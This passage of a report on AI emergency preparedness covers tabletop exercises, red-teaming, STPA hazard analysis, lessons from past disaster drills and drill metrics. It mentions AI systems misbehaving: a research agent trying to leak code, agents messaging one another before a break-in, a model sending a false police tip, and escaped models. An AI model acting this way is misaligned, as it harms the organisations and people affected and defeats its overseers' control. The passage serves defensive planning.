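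RAND has used the same format for other crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions in which 119 participants faced a pandemic after the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against natural outbreaks. In another scenario, which RAND ran six times, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, and an American company says it already has AGI and wants government support. According to Girven, participants needed a credible way to check the company's claim.

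### When a second model arrives

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, that dealt directly with rebuilding. RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila organised them. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model that the players' own government had funded, for large numbers of cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

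In the first turn, officials could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, though this meant admitting that they had backed a dangerous product. The second model removed most of that leverage because it made the same ability available for download, even if a government had spent the first turn forcing the developer to restrict FlowGPT.

Participants spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. According to Shamir and colleagues, the participants' priorities included agreed thresholds and independent technical testing. Governments could prepare both without knowing which model will cause the next emergency.

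### Other exercises, held and recommended

The US government and AI companies held their first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving an important AI system in June 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants concluded that such an attack would need a different response from an ordinary hack. The federal cybersecurity agency held a second exercise that September. In January 2025, it published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, which drew on both exercises.

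In Canada, the government's Privy Council Office and the policy institute CIGI spent a day on AI scenarios in spring 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, CIGI's resulting report, urges governments to prepare immediately for the worst scenarios but calls its findings preliminary.

General emergency exercises are much larger. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026) reports that more than 5,000 people took part in a two-day exercise in June 2026 that simulated attacks on ports and railways. In April 2026, the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, a multinational exercise that tested how countries share information and move staff during an outbreak. Neither exercise was specifically about AI, but a hospital or port needs many of the same skills whether a person or an AI agent has disabled its computers.

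Many other AI exercises are still only recommendations, which shouldn't count as evidence that anyone is prepared. NIST advises developers to run drills. Zhang and colleagues want companies, cloud providers and Chinese agencies to hold regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that US policymakers continue wargaming AI-enabled attacks.

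### How red teams inform plans

Testers who red-team a model look for dangerous abilities and for ways past its safeguards. Planners can use the results to learn what an escaped copy could do and how quickly. For example, GPT-6 Astra succeeded against AISI's simulated company network, so a hospital's plan should not depend on the attacker being slow or clumsy.

A red team can also test an organisation. Since 2014 the Bank of England has run a scheme in which testers imitate real attackers on banks' live systems, and only a few staff at each bank know about the test. EU law now requires important financial firms to hold similar tests at least every three years. An AI company could have testers try to remove a harmless file labelled as model weights, then measure how long security staff take to notice. If the staff take a day, the company would need to change any plan that assumes detection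 within an hour.

Two independent teams can help estimate how many weaknesses remain. If one team finds a weaknesses, the other finds b and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = a × b ÷ m

When two red teams test the same system separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many weaknesses it has. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because teams with similar training tend to find the same easy weaknesses and miss the same difficult ones.

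For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked standards for top-level red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness and incident-response playbooks third. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for a company that sells red-teaming, and independent reviewers checked it for bias. The World Internet Conference found stable arrangements for red-teaming and similar tests in fewer than 40% of the 24 countries it assessed.

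### What hazard analysis adds

Red-teamers may miss a failure in which every piece of software works as designed. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that aviation and other dangerous industries use, addresses this problem. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to an AI agent that does research inside a company and might leak sensitive code.

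Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then map who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. For every command on the map, they ask how giving it, not giving it, or getting its timing or duration wrong could lead to a loss. Finally, they work out why that might happen. The table applies these questions to an order to shut an agent down and adds an exercise for each answer.

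| How the order could go wrong | What staff could rehearse |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | An alert while the usual manager is on leave |
| Somebody gives it when nothing is wrong | A false alarm, followed by a quick restart |
| Somebody gives it too late | An alert in the middle of urgent commercial work |
| The system stays off too long | Checking the restart conditions and resuming work |

In one of Mylius's examples of a late shutdown, staff notice an agent trying to leak data. Because the company is under competitive pressure, they let the agent finish its work under closer watch, and the leak succeeds. The security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. The company could fix this by changing its rules rather than its software, giving whoever is on duty the power to stop a run.

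Hazard analysis doesn't have to take long. Two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to a service and found defects that, if fixed, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The companies could also share such scenarios with governments for use in tabletop exercises, as Mylius suggests. But analysts can examine only the controls they have mapped. If they don't know that agents can message one another through a shared internal system, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face break-in, they won't consider what could happen as a result.

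### When testing causes the emergency

Several of the AI incidents of 2026 began in tests, so preparing for an emergency can also cause one. This has happened in older fields too. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps in a blackout. In January 2018 a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency mistook an unannounced drill for an attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

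A live exercise needs its own emergency plan. Somebody outside the testing team should have the power to end it, and every message should carry a clear label. Testers should use the least capable system that can answer their question at first, and check that it is isolated before they begin. They also have to protect the results, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an attacker.

### Do exercises work?

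Three government exercises exposed serious weaknesses before real disasters. In July 2004 officials from 50 organisations worked through Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic in Britain. Crimson Contagion, a similar American exercise, ended in August 2019, about five months before the country's first confirmed case of COVID-19.

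| Exercise | Weaknesses it exposed | Repaired in time | Not repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | Rescue, medical care, shelter and transport for people without cars | Parts of the rescue and medical plans | Buses and drivers for the evacuation |
| Exercise Cygnus | Outdated emergency powers, too little capacity in social care | A draft emergency law | Extra capacity in social care |
| Crimson Contagion | Confusion over which federal agency led, shortages of masks and other supplies | Little or nothing | Leadership and supplies |

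After the Hurricane Pam exercise, follow-up work stalled for lack of money, and officials were still holding workshops on transport and shelter in July 2005. That April, the state had made its transport department responsible for evacuating people who needed transport. A US Senate inquiry later found that the department had done nothing to prepare. Assigning responsibility was not enough because nobody checked on progress. During Katrina, rescuers did use one idea from the exercise, taking people to nearby high ground first and moving them on later.

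Exercise Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the government had fully dealt with eight of them by June 2020, more than three and a half years after the exercise. Officials had put some of the work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The draft law was still useful, because ministers based the emergency Coronavirus Act of March 2020 partly on it.

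American officials had much less time after Crimson Contagion. In March 2020 the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks they thought the country would need in a year of severe pandemic. The exercise had shown confusion over the roles of the health department and the federal emergency agency, and that month the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to the emergency agency.

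These exercises are famous because disasters followed, so we can't use them to estimate how often an exercise finds a weakness that matters. But they suggest that finding weaknesses is easier than getting them repaired. If an exercise finds 80% of the serious weaknesses in a plan and officials repair 36% of those (the share repaired after Cygnus), they repair 29% of the total. An exercise that found every serious weakness would raise this only to 36%, while doubling the share of repairs would raise it to 58%. A government with a fixed budget may therefore do better to hold fewer exercises and spend more on repairs.

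Research on training is more encouraging, though most of it measures knowledge and confidence rather than performance in a disaster. At one Australian hospital, 9 of 50 staff passed a test of disaster knowledge before training and a simulated disaster, and 25 passed afterwards, but the study had no control group. A 2017 review of health emergency exercises by Skryabina and colleagues found that participants generally gained knowledge and confidence, but it found little evidence about how they performed in later emergencies.

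The evidence for reviewing performance afterwards is stronger. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples from studies of *debriefs*, in which people discuss what they did and what to change. On average, debriefs improved performance by about 25% compared with control groups. Exercises without a debrief may therefore lose much of their benefit.

Training can also improve results in real emergencies. A hospital in Bristol trained all its maternity staff to deal with births in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck. The share of these babies who were injured fell from 9.3% to 2.3%, according to a 2008 study by Draycott and colleagues. Other changes at the hospital might explain some of the fall. This emergency also happens often and has a known remedy, which isn't yet true of an escaped AI model. Drills are likely to help most with tasks closer to the maternity example, such as stopping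 a training run or revoking a password.

### What exercises miss

Designers can include only what they have thought of. The Hurricane Pam scenario included water flowing over the levees around New Orleans, but during Katrina floodwalls also collapsed. British planners concentrated on influenza, and Cygnus began several weeks into the pandemic, so it didn't test how to stop a new virus from spreading. Similarly, RAND's scenario assumed a robot insurgency, so it can't show how likely one is. Using past incidents and red-team results alongside invented scenarios would make exercises less dependent on what their designers can imagine.

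Participants also know that nothing is at stake. An official can disconnect an imaginary data centre without facing its customers or losing her job, so tabletop exercises probably make people look more decisive than they would be in a real emergency. Designers can reduce the problem by having someone play an angry customer or a lawyer, or by requiring participants to make a real phone call to whoever would have to approve the decision.

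Secrecy makes it harder to know whether anyone acted on the findings. The British government published its report on Cygnus only in October 2020, after a leak, and the public learned about Crimson Contagion from the *New York Times*. Governments have good reasons to hide details that could help an attacker, but they could publish how many fixes they had assigned and completed.

### Measuring readiness

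Companies and governments could report a few figures after every drill or incident, as the table shows.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Known example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first unauthorised action to the first alert | Under 15 minutes at OpenAI in September 2026; about two months for the false police tip sent by an Anthropic model |
| Time to reach someone with authority | From the alert until that person answers | No public figure |
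| Time to stop | From the alert until the system halts | About two and a half hours at OpenAI in September 2026 |
| Share of repairs completed | Repairs that passed a new test, divided by repairs assigned | 8 of 22 for Cygnus, without requiring a new test |

Measuring each stage separately shows which stages take longest. Making OpenAI's 35-second stop mechanism twice as fast would save about 17 seconds, but halving the time staff took in September would have saved more than an hour.

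Organisations can improve all these figures without becoming safer, for example by announcing drills in advance, holding them during office hours or finishing the easy repairs first. An outside auditor should choose the time of each drill, and reports should list serious repairs separately from minor ones.

One good result isn't enough to show that a company is reliable either. If a company meets its target in 22 unannounced drills in a row, an auditor can be about 90% confident that it would succeed at least 90% of the time under similar conditions. Running 22 monthly drills would take almost two years, and by then the company would probably have replaced its main model several times. Short weekly drills, such as phoning the person who can order a shutdown, would take about five months.
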